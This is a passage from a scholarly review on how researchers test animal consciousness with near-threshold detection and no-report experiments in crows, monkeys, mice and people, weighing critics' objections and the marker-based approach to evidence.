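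Crump and Birch propose instead varying how long a stimulus lasts in small steps and looking for a sudden change in performance, say at 50 milliseconds. Experimenters would then test for the same threshold in other abilities linked to consciousness in people, such as learning to associate two events separated by a gap, transferring what was learned by sight to touch, or unlearning a rule that has been reversed. If the threshold kept appearing at the same duration, signal strength alone would become a less plausible explanation, and there would be strong evidence for two kinds of processing. Whether the threshold marks awareness is less certain, because many of these abilities also need working memory, and a single limit on what enters working memory could produce the same sudden change in all of them. They acknowledge that the programme is demanding and may reveal nothing about snails or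 earthworms, which have fewer abilities to test.

Hampton is more critical of the study in his 2021 commentary, *Animal consciousness*. He objects to the term "double dissociation", which normally requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes. The experimenters varied only the length of the cue, in one task. Crump and Birch keep the term but accept that others define it more narrowly. Adding the chest game doesn't meet Hampton's standard either, because it also varies only cue length.

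Hampton mainly objects that the study has no theory of what consciousness does. People can learn grammatical rules and complicated motor skills unconsciously, so he finds it odd that they should need consciousness "simply to look away from a star". Without an explanation, the experiment adds one more similarity between monkeys and people to a list that already includes blindsight and types of memory. He also cites work showing that monkeys and people with healthy brains can locate stimuli they fail to detect if the displays are suitable. Hampton considers himself agnostic about inferences of consciousness in animals, and thinks people can treat animals as conscious for ethical reasons while demanding better evidence in science.

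His demand for a theory is reasonable, but it may be too strict a condition for learning anything from behaviour. Doctors used fever as a sign of infection before they could explain it, but they could confirm the infection in other ways, whereas here the confirmation comes only from people. In their article, the researchers say that the method removes a long-standing ambiguity about what governs animal behaviour, but in the conference summary they infer conscious awareness "or a similarly characterized processing mode", which allows for the critics' reading. Ben-Haim and his colleague Steve Chang also conceded to Yale Daily News, in *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, that proving conscious experience in animals is a challenge.

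### Shifting the threshold from inside the cortex

Researchers can also test a yes/no answer by changing the neural activity thought to produce it. Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues did this in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), using mice that licked when they felt a weak deflection of a whisker. They studied layer 5 pyramidal neurons in S1, large cells whose bodies lie deep in the cortex and whose longest branch, the apical dendrite, reaches towards its surface. They measured calcium in the apical dendrites, where it rises sharply during strong activity.

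As the deflections got stronger, the dendritic signals rose along much the same curve as the mice's detection rate. The signals also predicted which threshold deflections a mouse would miss. In a conference abstract with the same title, Larkum reports that when the mouse detected the stimulus, activity rose in about 20% of the neurons and fell in about 5%. Suppressing the dendrites raised the detection threshold, and activating them with light lowered it.

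*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* builds the proposed mechanism into a computer model of the task. When a neuron fires, the impulse also travels back up its dendrite. If the dendrite is receiving enough input from elsewhere at that moment, the combination triggers a long calcium signal, which makes the cell body fire a rapid burst. The cell therefore responds most strongly when a signal from the whisker coincides with input from other parts of the brain. In the mice, bursts marked hits and false alarms but not misses or correct rejections.

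This differs from the S1 recordings in monkeys, where firing did not predict the answer. The species differ, but so do the measurements. If only a fifth of the neurons carry the relevant signal, and do so in bursts, an average over many ordinary S1 cells could easily miss it.

Activating the dendrites also made mice lick when nothing had touched the whisker. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* suggests that the mice experienced an illusory touch, an interpretation it calls "bold but highly plausible". The currents in the monkeys' premotor cortex raised the same possibility, though an illusory touch is somewhat more believable when the activated area is sensory than when it plans movements. But the mice reported touch by licking, so anything that made them readier to lick would also count as detection.

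The anatomy doesn't settle the matter either. Layer 5 neurons come in two classes, one that sends its output to other cortical areas and one that sends it to structures below the cortex (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020, *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*). The bursts in the model come from the second class. Signals leaving the cortex could help to make a stimulus conscious by returning through the thalamus, but they could also help to trigger a lick. Larkum notes that the 2016 study did not identify where the input to the dendrites came from. *Apical amplification* treats these dendrites as a possible cellular mechanism of conscious perception, but says that direct evidence would be extremely difficult to get.

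*Mild Focal Cooling Decouples Dendrites to Reconfigure Cortical Output* (2026) found that slightly cooling S1 altered the dendrites of layer 5 neurons and changed how mice behaved in a whisker detection task. Cooling is less specific than light because it reaches all the tissue under the probe.

Combining the causal test with waiting times would give a better check than either alone. Experimenters could let mice bet on their answers and use light to activate the dendrites on some blank trials. If the light merely made the mice readier to lick, they should soon give up waiting after the false alarms it caused. If they waited as long as they did after detecting a weak but real touch, the light would have produced something they treated as evidence of a touch. That could be a feeling in the whisker or a strengthened signal that the mice never felt.

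## Separating perception from movement, reward and task relevance

A mouse that licks when light activates its dendrites may feel a touch or may only be readier to lick. Ordinary recordings are ambiguous in the same way, because "yes" and "no" trials differ in more than what the animal perceived. The animal plans a different movement, remembers a different answer and may expect a different reward. On "yes" trials it was probably also paying more attention, and it processes a stimulus further when the stimulus matters to the task. Neural activity that correlates with any of these can be mistaken for activity that correlates with awareness.

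### What else changes with the answer

The simplest control for movement is a delay between the stimulus and the answer, but an animal that already knows which action means "present" can plan it during the delay. Van Vugt's monkeys and de Lafuente and Romo's monkeys could do this. The crows learned which response to make only from a rule cue shown after the square had gone, so they could not plan it earlier.

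The rule cue does not control for memory, because the crow has to remember "square" or "no square" until the cue appears. Changing how the animal answers doesn't help, since any delayed answer requires memory. To control for memory, the experimenter needs some trials that require no answer.

Such trials also control for task relevance, because the stimulus is equally relevant on hits and misses. But only a stimulus the animal has noticed can prompt it to categorise what it saw, judge its confidence and prepare a response. *No-report paradigms* (2015) argues that requiring reports had biased the search for the neural correlates of consciousness for decades.

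Attention differs from the other factors because it can come before the percept. Paßler (2023), in *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, separates processes that make awareness more likely from those that follow it, and describes a finding that certain fast brain rhythms, up to 50 milliseconds before a stimulus appears, predict whether a person will see it. An experimenter can direct attention to the stimulus location on every trial, with a cue or a second task at the same spot, but attention will still vary from trial to trial.

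### How reward moves the criterion

Suppose that a monkey does a yes/no task in which half the trials are blank, and that its d′ is 1.5. A hit earns R_hit drops of juice, a correct rejection earns R_cr drops, and mistakes earn nothing. The monkey earns most if it answers "yes" whenever a stimulus is more than R_cr ÷ R_hit times as likely as a blank. With two equally wide bell curves, the logarithm of these odds is d′ multiplied by the distance of the internal signal above the midpoint, so the best criterion is

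c = ln(R_cr ÷ R_hit) ÷ d′

| Drops for a hit | Drops for a correct rejection | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.73 | 93% | 49% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 51% | 7% |

The circles and the monkey's eyesight are the same in all three rows, but the monkey misses 7% of the circles under one reward scheme and 49% under another. When a hit earns three drops, the monkey gets about 165 drops per 100 trials instead of 155 if it moves its cut-off away from the midpoint.

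Equal payoffs remove this bias, but the monkey may still expect more juice after one answer than the other. A cautious monkey with 50% hits and 5% false alarms is right on 91% of its "yes" answers but only 66% of its "no" answers. A neuron that signals expected reward would therefore fire more on hits than on misses, even if the monkey had no experience of the circle.

A better design varies the reward within a session, so that hits earn more juice in some blocks and correct rejections earn more in others. The experimenter can then check whether a neuron's activity tracks the monkey's answer or the amount of juice. This doesn't show whether a lower criterion changes what the monkey sees, a question the faint-patch experiment addressed in people.

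### Reading the percept from the eyes

Some experimenters drop the trained answer and infer what the animal perceives from its eye movements. Most of these no-report designs use binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image. People see one image for a few seconds, then the other, rather than a blend, although the display doesn't change.

Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaques upward-moving stripes in one eye and downward-moving stripes in the other. When an observer sees a moving pattern, the eyes reflexively drift along with it and then jump back, so the direction of the drift indicates which pattern the monkey is perceiving. The monkeys had never learned to report what they saw. They earned juice for keeping their gaze inside a large window around the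 stripes, whichever direction they perceived.

The team recorded from 987 units (single neurons or small groups of them) in the lower part of the outer prefrontal cortex. Among units that preferred one direction when it appeared alone, 76% fired more on average when the monkey's perception spontaneously switched to that direction, though only 40% did so to a statistically significant degree. In single sessions, a classifier identified the perceived direction about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Classifiers trained on trials when the stripes actually changed direction also worked on rivalry trials, which is good evidence that the neurons' activity reflects the perceived direction and not just the switch.

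The eye movements are themselves a confound, since they change with the percept. To test their influence, the team had the monkeys watch stripes drifting in a single direction, either with their eyes free to follow or while staring at a fixed spot. A classifier trained on neural activity from one condition could identify the direction in the other, so the activity does not reflect eye movements alone. But in the second half of each one-second presentation, the neurons distinguished the directions better when the eyes were free, so eye movements probably account for some of the signal. The control also used stripes that were not in rivalry.

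The reflex is imperfect evidence of experience. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, point out that it persists in monkeys under low doses of the anaesthetic ketamine, which diminish awareness. They instead inferred what a monkey perceived from which of two spots it followed with its eyes. They showed a face to one eye and an object to the other, each with its own small spot that jumped to a new place every 800 milliseconds. The monkey's task was to keep looking at the spot, and if it perceived the face, it would generally see and follow only the face's spot. Since the spots jumped among four positions, the direction of an eye movement did not depend on which image the monkey perceived.

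Six people did the same task while pressing buttons to report what they saw, and their eye movements matched these reports on an average of 93% of trials. Monkeys that could already hold their gaze on a spot learned the task within two days.

Hesse and Tsao recorded from two face-responsive patches of the temporal cortex. Of the cells that distinguished the face from the object, 57% in the middle patch and 73% in the patch further forward followed the percept during rivalry. An earlier experiment in which monkeys reported their percept with a lever found about 90% in this part of the brain. Hesse and Tsao's monkeys did not report their percept, but the paper gives several other possible reasons for the difference, including different recording sites and occasional mistakes in inferring the percept from the monkeys' gaze.

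They also found that the cells carried information about the image the monkey was not perceiving. They paired image A with image B in some blocks and with image C in others, then analyzed the periods when the monkey perceived A. A classifier correctly identified the hidden image as B or C 74% of the time, compared with 88% when B or C was the perceived image. Cells that responded strongly to the perceived image also tended to respond strongly to the hidden one. This matters for detection experiments because a neuron can follow the animal's answer well above chance and still carry a good deal of information about stimuli the animal did not see.

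Results from the front of the brain are harder to reconcile. In a 2014 brain-scan study by Frässle and colleagues, frontal activity during switches in rivalry became minor when people no longer had to report them, which suggested that the activity came from reporting. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scans could miss a real signal because, in their monkeys, sites that preferred opposite directions lay as little as 0.4 millimetres apart, and a scanner would average them together. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review, argues that none of the early studies of this kind unambiguously shows that frontal activity is a by-product of reporting.

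In rivalry experiments, the images are easy to see and the animal always perceives something. These experiments therefore test whether neurons follow what the animal perceives, while a detection task tests whether it perceives a stimulus at all.

### Faint faces that need no answer

Researchers have also tested people near the threshold without requiring them to report what they saw. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022), Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues flashed a face for 50 milliseconds at a strength people detected about half the time. Participants had to answer only about faces in some parts of the screen, for example the four quadrants, and could ignore identical faces in the middle. After people saw a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more, and they made fewer microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements. A program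 used these signs to classify the faces participants didn't have to answer about as seen or unseen.

In scalp recordings, a negative wave 175 to 225 milliseconds after the face, called the visual awareness negativity, was larger for seen faces whether or not people had to report them. The later P3 wave, from 350 to 650 milliseconds, depended on whether people had to report. In brain scans, blood flow rose about three seconds after a seen face in visual areas, the thalamus, the midbrain, and frontal and parietal areas linked to attention, with or without a report. At six seconds, most of the increases appeared only when people had to report.

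The sorting method complicates these results, because pupils also widen with general arousal. When the team applied the same program to gaps between faces, it labelled some of the gaps "perceived", and many of the same arousal and attention areas were more active during those gaps. Most of the network remained after the team removed activity linked to each of the three eye signs, but sorting by pupil size may still have produced part of what remained. The fusiform gyrus, a visual area that responds to faces, was more active after seen faces than in the "perceived" gaps, so its activity is more likely to reflect seeing a face.

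Cohen and colleagues avoided sorting individual trials in their experiment with masked faces, described earlier. Twenty-five people saw 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of the faces as the interval before the mask lengthened. In the half of the experiment without reports, participants watched for green rings, which appeared equally often with and without a face. The rings kept their attention on the right place, and the intervals came in random order, so attention beforehand should not have differed between intervals.

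The team decided in advance that a signal of awareness must stay flat between the two shortest intervals, rise at each of the next two steps, and stay flat between the two longest. A wave over the front and centre of the head, which they call the N2, met all four conditions without reports but not with them. They suspect that the P3b, the part of the P3 most often linked to awareness, overlapped the N2 and hid it. People with a small P3b showed hints of the pattern, but this analysis was exploratory.

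The visual awareness negativity also did not consistently track whether people saw the faces. It grew from the shortest interval to the next, although people saw almost no faces at either. When people made no reports, it did not grow between the 50 and 67 millisecond intervals, even though the share of faces people saw rose from 58% to 89%.

In both studies the P3 depended on the task, but the results for earlier activity conflict. The visual awareness negativity held up as a marker of awareness in one study but not the other, and in Kronemer and colleagues' data the activity at 275 to 325 milliseconds was larger when people had to report. The designs may explain part of the conflict. When identical faces are divided into seen and unseen, the seen ones will tend to be those that produced a stronger signal, so a wave that merely follows signal strength will look like a sign of awareness. Varying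 the strength in steps can reveal this. But Cohen and colleagues had to match brain waves from one half of the experiment with answers from the other, and they acknowledge that they can only assume people saw the faces equally often in both. The case against the P3b is stronger, since it was absent without reports even at the longest interval, when people almost certainly saw the faces.

### The bored monkey

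A subject with nothing to report may still think about what it sees. Block, in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), calls this the bored monkey problem. Monkeys in rivalry experiments spend hours watching stripes drift up and down, with nothing to do except control their gaze. A person in that position might well think "up" when the stripes went up and "down" when they went down. If monkeys do something similar, electrodes in the prefrontal cortex could be picking up the thought instead of the percept. Daydreaming about something else would not cause this problem, because those thoughts would not change along with the percept.

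Some experiments partly address this problem. Kapoor and colleagues never taught their monkeys to categorise the stripes, so the animals had no trained response to suppress. Block accepts this point about similar earlier recordings, but a monkey needs no training to notice which way something moves. Hesse and Tsao's monkeys had to follow a jumping spot, which left them less opportunity to think about faces, though a thought as simple as "face" takes little time or effort.

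Block wants designs in which thoughts cannot follow the percept, and thinks that Brascamp and colleagues built one in 2015. They showed each eye a cloud of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. Every few seconds the dominant eye switched, which also changed the direction people saw. People easily noticed these switches when the two clouds had different colours, but detected them eight times less often, no better than chance, when the colours were the same, because the switches looked just like the ordinary changes. Brain scans then showed no reliable difference in frontal activity between periods with and without a switch.

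Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, reply that people still think during this experiment, and the design only ensures that they think similar things in both kinds of period. The experimenter can match people's thoughts only by making the conditions indistinguishable, which means they also look the same. Every theory then predicts the same frontal activity in both, including theories on which the frontal cortex is essential to awareness. They conclude that the experiment shows only that frontal areas do not cause the switches.

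Block, in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020), responds that clouds of dots, unlike faces and houses, don't invite much thought. He also argues that the two percepts do differ, although people don't notice, and that rivalry works by strengthening one representation while weakening the other. If the prefrontal cortex held the contents of experience, this rise and fall should be detectable there. But it might not show up in a brain scan because, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, neighbouring sites can have opposite preferences. Electrode recordings during Brascamp's task would be a much better test.

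A design like Brascamp's could not work for detection. Subjects don't notice its switches, whereas a hit differs from a miss because the subject notices something, and the subject can think about anything it notices. Experimenters can keep subjects busy, but if they made seeing a faint circle indistinguishable to the subject from not seeing it, they would lose the difference they want to study.

### Which experiments control for what

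In the table, "yes" means the design removes the difference between the conditions it compares, and "partly" means it reduces or measures that difference. None of the designs controls for private thoughts about the stimulus.

| Experiment | Planned movement | Expected reward | Attention | Memory of the answer | Task relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowey and Stoerig: monkeys without V1, blank square | no | no | no | does not arise | no |
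| Yoshida and Isa: monkeys without V1, two tasks in one session | no | partly | partly | does not arise | no |
| De Lafuente and Romo: monkeys, touch | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Van Vugt and colleagues: monkeys, faint circles | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Nieder and colleagues: crows, rule cue | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Kapoor and colleagues: monkeys, rivalry | partly | yes | no | yes | yes |
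| Hesse and Tsao: monkeys, rivalry | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kronemer and colleagues: people, faint faces | partly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cohen and colleagues: people, masked faces | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |

Some entries are matters of judgement. Yoshida and Isa are rated "partly" for reward because they measured the monkeys' criterion and allowed for it, and "partly" for attention because the monkeys passed the same test with faint spots in the normal field. Van Vugt's team measured signs of the monkeys' state before each circle appeared but could not hold that state constant. De Lafuente and Romo's partial controls come from trials in which a visual cue showed the monkey which button to press.

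All the animals tested with faint stimuli had to answer, while the monkeys that did not have to answer watched images that were easy to see. An experimenter could try to test monkeys with faint stimuli without requiring an answer by adapting the method used with faint faces. A monkey would learn to answer "yes" or "no" to faint circles in some places, and the experimenter would measure how its pupils and blinks change when it answers "yes". The experimenter would then use those changes to classify circles in other places, where no answer ever earns juice, as detected or missed. This would remove most of the confounds in the table, but the eye changes would indicate awareness only if the trained "yes" did.

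## Whether a trained response is a report of experience

Researchers could use pupils and blinks to sort faint faces into seen and unseen because people had first told them which faces they saw. With an animal, researchers have to rely on the trained "yes" instead. Some call it a report of what the animal experienced. Others call it a perceptual decision, a choice between "present" and "absent" based on sensory evidence, and argue that nobody can tell from it whether the animal experienced anything.

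### The case for calling it a report

Nieder and colleagues define sensory consciousness as having experiences that one can access and report, a definition that Gutfreund quotes. They argue that their crows meet it because a crow can give different answers to the same faint square, and because it cannot plan its movement until the rule cue appears after the delay. They conclude that the crow holds its percept in mind until the cue.

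*In search for consciousness in animals* (Nieder, 2022) sets out which behaviour Nieder counts as evidence of consciousness. He assumes by default that complex behaviour does not require consciousness, since a sea turtle's spinal cord can control scratching by itself and a severed octopus arm still responds to harmful stimuli. He doesn't count a delay between stimulus and response as evidence either. A male zebrafish that approaches the larger of two groups of females after a wait could have chosen its direction when it saw the groups and swum later.

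Nieder thinks it matters when the animal can choose its response. If it has to combine what it perceived with information that arrives later, it must keep the percept active in working memory, which he regards as conscious, though he cites researchers who disagree. The crow's task meets this condition because the rule cue comes after the stimulus. By this standard and a similar one for voluntary attention, he finds evidence of consciousness in mammals and birds, none in reptiles and amphibians, and rudimentary signs in some bony fishes. Among invertebrates, he sees possible evidence only in honeybees.

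The weak point is the step from working memory to consciousness. Nieder calls working memory diagnostic in the sense that it is necessary for consciousness but "maybe not sufficient". If so, an animal without working memory isn't conscious, but an animal with it might not be either. Finding working memory still raises the probability, by an amount that depends on how often unconscious animals have it:

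odds of consciousness afterwards = odds beforehand ÷ (share of unconscious species that have working memory)

Nieder compares working memory to cells, whose presence in an organism is diagnostic of life, but dead animals also have cells. Assuming all conscious species have working memory, finding it in a species would double the odds that the species is conscious if half of all unconscious species had it too. If nearly all of them did, finding it would barely change the odds.

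### Gutfreund's objections

Gutfreund, a neurobiologist at the Technion in Israel, admires the crow experiment as a study of decisions. He raises three objections to the claim that it reveals consciousness:

1. The crows do not report their experience. They decide whether to follow the rule for "square" or the rule for "no square", and an animal could make that decision without feeling anything.
2. Every perceptual decision involves answering one way or the other to the same sensory input. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a neural correlate of consciousness from a neural correlate of the decision, and similar findings in other species did not lead to claims about consciousness.
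3. All animals make choices that depend on both noisy sensory evidence and their internal state, and the brain has to represent those choices somehow. If this were enough, every behaving animal would be conscious.

Crump and Birch describe an experiment that illustrates the second objection. In 2001 Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme trained monkeys to look towards a stimulus if they saw it and to keep their gaze still if they didn't. Activity in V1 predicted the monkeys' answers when the stimulus was obvious, but not when it was barely visible. The researchers suggested only that the activity might reflect an intermediate stage between sensing and deciding. Crump and Birch add that the crow neurons might have signalled that the square was unexpected, or that the bird needed to change its default response.

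The third objection is the weakest because it doesn't account for the rule cue. A worm that turns towards a smell only sometimes has made a choice, but the choice is a movement. The crow has to keep its answer separate from any movement, and Gutfreund himself says that not all animals can learn to do this. We can therefore accept the crow's answer as a report without accepting the worm's turn as one. The crow may still, however, make a flexible decision without feeling anything.

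Nieder and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness, and appeal to access consciousness instead. Gutfreund replies that the term makes sense only if it implies phenomenal consciousness, since otherwise all animals, and any other system that adapts its behaviour, would have access consciousness. That conclusion doesn't follow from Block's definition, since an adaptive reflex doesn't make information available for reasoning. The crow's memory of the square comes closer to meeting the definition, since the crow can act on it in two ways, but the experiment did not show that the crow could use it for anything else. The results are therefore modest evidence of access consciousness. Gutfreund is right that they don't by themselves show that the crow has phenomenal consciousness.

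### People who answer with a button

The first objection seems to apply to people as well. A volunteer who presses a key to report a vibration also makes a perceptual decision, and the key press alone doesn't show whether the volunteer felt anything. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish sentience, researchers always study phenomenal consciousness through access consciousness, which in people usually means self-report. If access consciousness could never be evidence of experience, human reports wouldn't be evidence either, and there would be no basis for saying that blindsight patients or people shown masked images lack awareness. Gutfreund accepts that noticeable stimuli make people consciously aware, so he doesn't go that far.

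The instructions could justify treating people differently from animals. A volunteer has understood the sentence "press the key if you feel something" and can say afterwards what the key press meant. G.Y. could explain that he had not seen a moving spot but "knew" that it had moved. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can move little more than the eyes, answers with movements as simple as the crow's nod. Doctors treat these movements as reports because the patient understood language before the illness. Whether a response is a report therefore depends mostly on what the subject understands, which the response alone doesn't show.

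This is a real difference between people and crows, but language doesn't solve the problem entirely. Children learn the word "see" from adults who can check what is in front of the child but not what the child experiences, much as a trainer can check the screen but not the crow's percept. People believe that others mean the same thing by the word because others behave like them and have similar brains and histories. The case for animals relies on a weaker version of this argument from similarity.

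Ben-Haim's team used people's reports to show that their masked-star task separates conscious from unconscious perception, then found the same pattern in monkeys. They assumed that the same pattern of behaviour has the same cause in both species. Gutfreund calls this reasoning circular because it leads back to the original question of whether an animal that responds like a human also feels as a human does. The experiment does leave that question open, but the reasoning isn't circular, because the assumption is different from the conclusion that monkeys are aware. The assumption may be false, and it is more doubtful the less the species resembles humans. But if similarity could never count as evidence of awareness, it couldn't count for other people either.

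### What rewards teach the animal to express

The crow learned its answers from rewards, which might make them poor expressions of experience. Suppose a crow's experience separates squares from blanks with a d′ of 1, and unconscious signals combined with that experience raise the d′ to 1.5. With half the trials blank and a cut-off at the midpoint, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), which is 69% for experience alone and 77% for all the signals together. A crow that learned to use all the signals would earn about 80 more rewards per thousand trials than one that used experience alone. The training would therefore favour answers that matched the screen better than the crow's experience did.

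Crump and Birch, citing Nieder, report that one crow had about 26,000 training trials and the other about 41,000. They ask whether, after so much practice, a head movement is a report of experience or a trained response to a stimulus that the bird doesn't consciously perceive.

However, after thousands of trials, Yoshida and Isa's monkeys still missed close to half of the affected-field spots in the yes/no task, and they did not learn to use all the information they had. This suggests that rewards can't make every signal in the brain available for a yes/no answer. The answer depends on a narrower set of signals, which may or may not be the conscious ones.

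As an example of unconscious control, Crump and Birch cite experiments in which people stop a movement after a masked "stop" signal that they don't consciously see, and they compare this to the crow's keeping still. The comparison isn't very close, because the stop signal always calls for the same response, while the right response to the square depends on the rule cue. To guide the crow's response, an unconscious signal would have to last through the delay and then combine with the colour of the cue.

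Crump and Birch cite a review of masked stimuli, which found that such stimuli affect a small range of responses that people have already prepared. When people consciously perceive a stimulus, by contrast, they can make new plans and respond in new ways. Crump and Birch infer that people are good subjects for research on consciousness more because they can easily give untrained reports than because they have language. An animal's response would likewise be better evidence of experience if it went beyond what the animal was trained to do.

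A simple test would be to show a trained crow new kinds of stimuli, such as a moving dot or a coloured patch, on a few unrewarded trials. If it answered "present" the first time it saw each one, "present" would mean something like "something appeared" rather than "a grey square like the ones that earned me food". The same test would help interpret the responses of the monkeys that had lost V1, which may have touched the blank square because the light looked unlike the rewarded ones. A harder test would use another sense. Crump and Birch describe bumblebees that learned to approach either a sphere or a cube, which they could see but not touch. In the dark, where they had to rely on touch, they spent more time on the shape that had earned the reward.

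Transfer of this kind would show what category the answer expresses, but not whether the animal experiences anything when it uses the category. Few people would conclude from the bee experiment alone that bees are conscious. Crump and Birch think the link with consciousness is stronger when an animal has to combine information across time, across features such as colour and shape, and across senses. But they also cite studies suggesting that people can combine information from different senses without awareness, so this ability isn't a certain sign of consciousness.

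### Whether learning the task requires awareness

If people can't learn such a task without awareness, an animal that learns it would probably be aware too. "Without awareness" can mean that the learner doesn't know what they have learned, or that they don't consciously perceive the stimulus they are learning about. Evidence for one kind of unconscious learning is often irrelevant to the other.

Most evidence for unconscious learning concerns whether learners know what they have learned. Ehret and Romand (2022), in *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, note that people and animals usually acquire skills and habits without being aware that they are learning. Hampton cites people with amnesia who learn the rules of an artificial grammar, and patients with Alzheimer's disease who learn to trace shapes seen in a mirror. Because these people could see the letters and shapes, their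 learning shows that the crows might have picked up the rules without knowing it, but not that an animal can learn to answer questions about a stimulus it never consciously sees.

Evidence about unseen stimuli is scarcer and mixed. In trace conditioning, a signal such as a tone ends before the event it predicts, such as a puff of air to the eye, so the learner has to connect events separated in time. Crump and Birch report that people do this only when they consciously perceive the stimuli. They find it somewhat plausible that the crows' 2.5-second delay requires conscious perception for the same reason. Griffin and Speck (2004) similarly argue in *New evidence of animal consciousness* that some types of conditioning require people to be aware of the relation between the two events, which suggests a comparable awareness in animals that learn the same way. Ehret and Romand, however, cite a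 study in which people held visual information in working memory for up to four seconds without awareness. That is longer than the crows' delay, and the finding weakens Nieder's assumption that working memory is conscious.

Neither monkeys nor people learned to use the masked stars in the treasure-chest game, which is some evidence that learning from rewards fails when the learner doesn't see the stimulus. Crump and Birch make a weaker claim about reversal learning, in which the reward switches from one stimulus to another. They claim that people at least learn the switch faster when they can see the stimuli clearly.

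Even if learning the task required conscious perception, that would be evidence about the training trials more than the test trials. The crows learned with bright squares and blank screens, so they would have had to see the bright squares consciously. Once trained, they could have given the same answer to a faint square without consciously seeing it. People need awareness to learn many actions that they can later perform without it. The argument from learning could therefore support the claim that crows have visual experience, but it leaves open whether a "yes" on a near-threshold trial reports such an experience.

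### Counting markers instead of seeking proof

Many researchers now treat each result as a marker, evidence that makes consciousness more likely without proving it, and have given up looking for a single decisive test. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues are prominent defenders of this approach. The markers Dung (2022) lists include certain kinds of learning, a preference for painkillers, weighing an injury against a reward, being fooled by illusions, and drawing pessimistic conclusions in ambiguous situations.

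Finding a marker multiplies the odds that the animal is conscious by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the marker in a conscious animal divided by the probability of finding it in an unconscious one. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and each marker is three times as likely in conscious animals, three independent markers raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if all three are effects of a single capacity, such as a good working memory, the first raises the probability to 75% and the other two add nothing. This is a serious problem for the crow task, trace conditioning and reversal learning, which may all draw on working memory.

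Nieder objects that many of the markers of consciousness are abilities that can work without it, and doubts that combining them could produce it. This objection treats the markers as components of consciousness, but their defenders treat them as evidence for it. A cough and a fever can each occur without pneumonia, but together they make pneumonia more likely. Nieder's objection would be correct if each ability were just as common in unconscious animals as in conscious ones, because each likelihood ratio would then be 1, and no number of such markers would make consciousness more likely.

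Gutfreund in effect makes this claim when he says that a decision without experience is "equally consistent" with the crow data. The phrase can mean that the data rule out neither possibility, or that the data are equally probable under both. The first is true, but the second needs an argument. Footprints in snow leading to a door could have been made by someone walking there or by a prankster with boots on poles, but the two explanations aren't equally likely. Defenders of the marker approach have to explain why an animal that sees the square would be more likely to behave as the crows did than one that only detects it. At present, that explanation relies almost entirely on evidence from humans.

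That makes similarity to people important, and the case for it is strongest in other primates. Monkeys inherited much of their visual system from an ancestor they share with humans, so if a brain mechanism produces both a report and an experience in people, the simplest assumption is that it does the same in monkeys. Hampton describes similar parallels in memory. In both people and monkeys, damage to the temporal lobes impairs kinds of memory that people experience consciously, and damage to the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, impairs kinds that are often unconscious in people.

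The argument works only if scientists have identified the mechanism that matters for experience, and not just the one for making decisions. They disagree about this even in people. Crump and Birch point out that the results from monkeys without V1 can't convince anyone who doubts that monkeys are conscious, because they won't accept the yes/no answer as a report. The experiments bear more directly on whether conscious vision in monkeys, if it exists, depends on the same brain regions as in people. The crow forebrain evolved separately, so it is doubtful that crows even share the mechanism.

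Ehret and Romand try to extend the argument to other animals using the timing of brain waves. In people, they say, activity over sensory areas about 200 to 250 milliseconds after a stimulus accompanies awareness of it, and wider activity after that accompanies conscious thought and action. They found similar signals in mammals and in the one bird species they had data for, but the results for fish, cephalopods and insects were inconclusive. They acknowledge that the earlier signal sometimes appeared in people who said they were unaware of the stimulus, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient for awareness. Finding it in an animal, like finding working memory, therefore does not establish that the animal is aware of the stimulus.

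Recent reviews of bird consciousness draw more from the crow's answer than these arguments justify. In *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) assume that corvids are conscious and ask what their experience is like, using five dimensions proposed by Birch and colleagues, such as the richness of the senses and the unity of experience over time. They describe the first wave of neural activity in the crow experiment as unconscious detection of the square and the second as conscious perception of it. This interpretation depends on their starting assumption, so it isn't independent support for the 2020 study. Maldarelli and Güntürkün also call the crow's answer a subjective report, but they say the evidence on bird consciousness doesn't yet allow a strong conclusion.

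Crump and Birch conclude that neural recordings can't replace behavioural evidence. If crows gave flexible, untrained reports that combined different kinds of information, the case for their consciousness would rest on those reports, and finding that the NCL produces them would neither strengthen nor weaken it. On their view, the 2020 recordings could show where crows process what they consciously see only after behaviour had shown that they consciously see anything.

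### What evidence an agnostic could accept

The dispute became more public in April 2024, when a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. According to Gutfreund, the group claimed strong scientific evidence for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and considered consciousness plausible in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) illustrated the second claim with bumblebees that rolled small wooden balls, apparently for fun.

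Some critics think the declaration is too confident, though they don't rule out the possibility of evidence for animal consciousness. Hakwan Lau, writing in The Transmitter, would like to believe that birds and other mammals are conscious, but calls the findings suggestive and far from definitive. He argues that announcing strong evidence implies that scientists can already measure consciousness reliably, and that declaring a consensus too early could delay better measures. Basile and Brown, in *Declaring Animal Consciousness Does Not Benefit Comparative Cognition*, say such declarations "grossly overstate our meager evidence". Wasserman (2026), in *The Siren Song of Animal Consciousness*, thinks the study of animals has advanced by focusing on behaviour, without theories about what animals experience.

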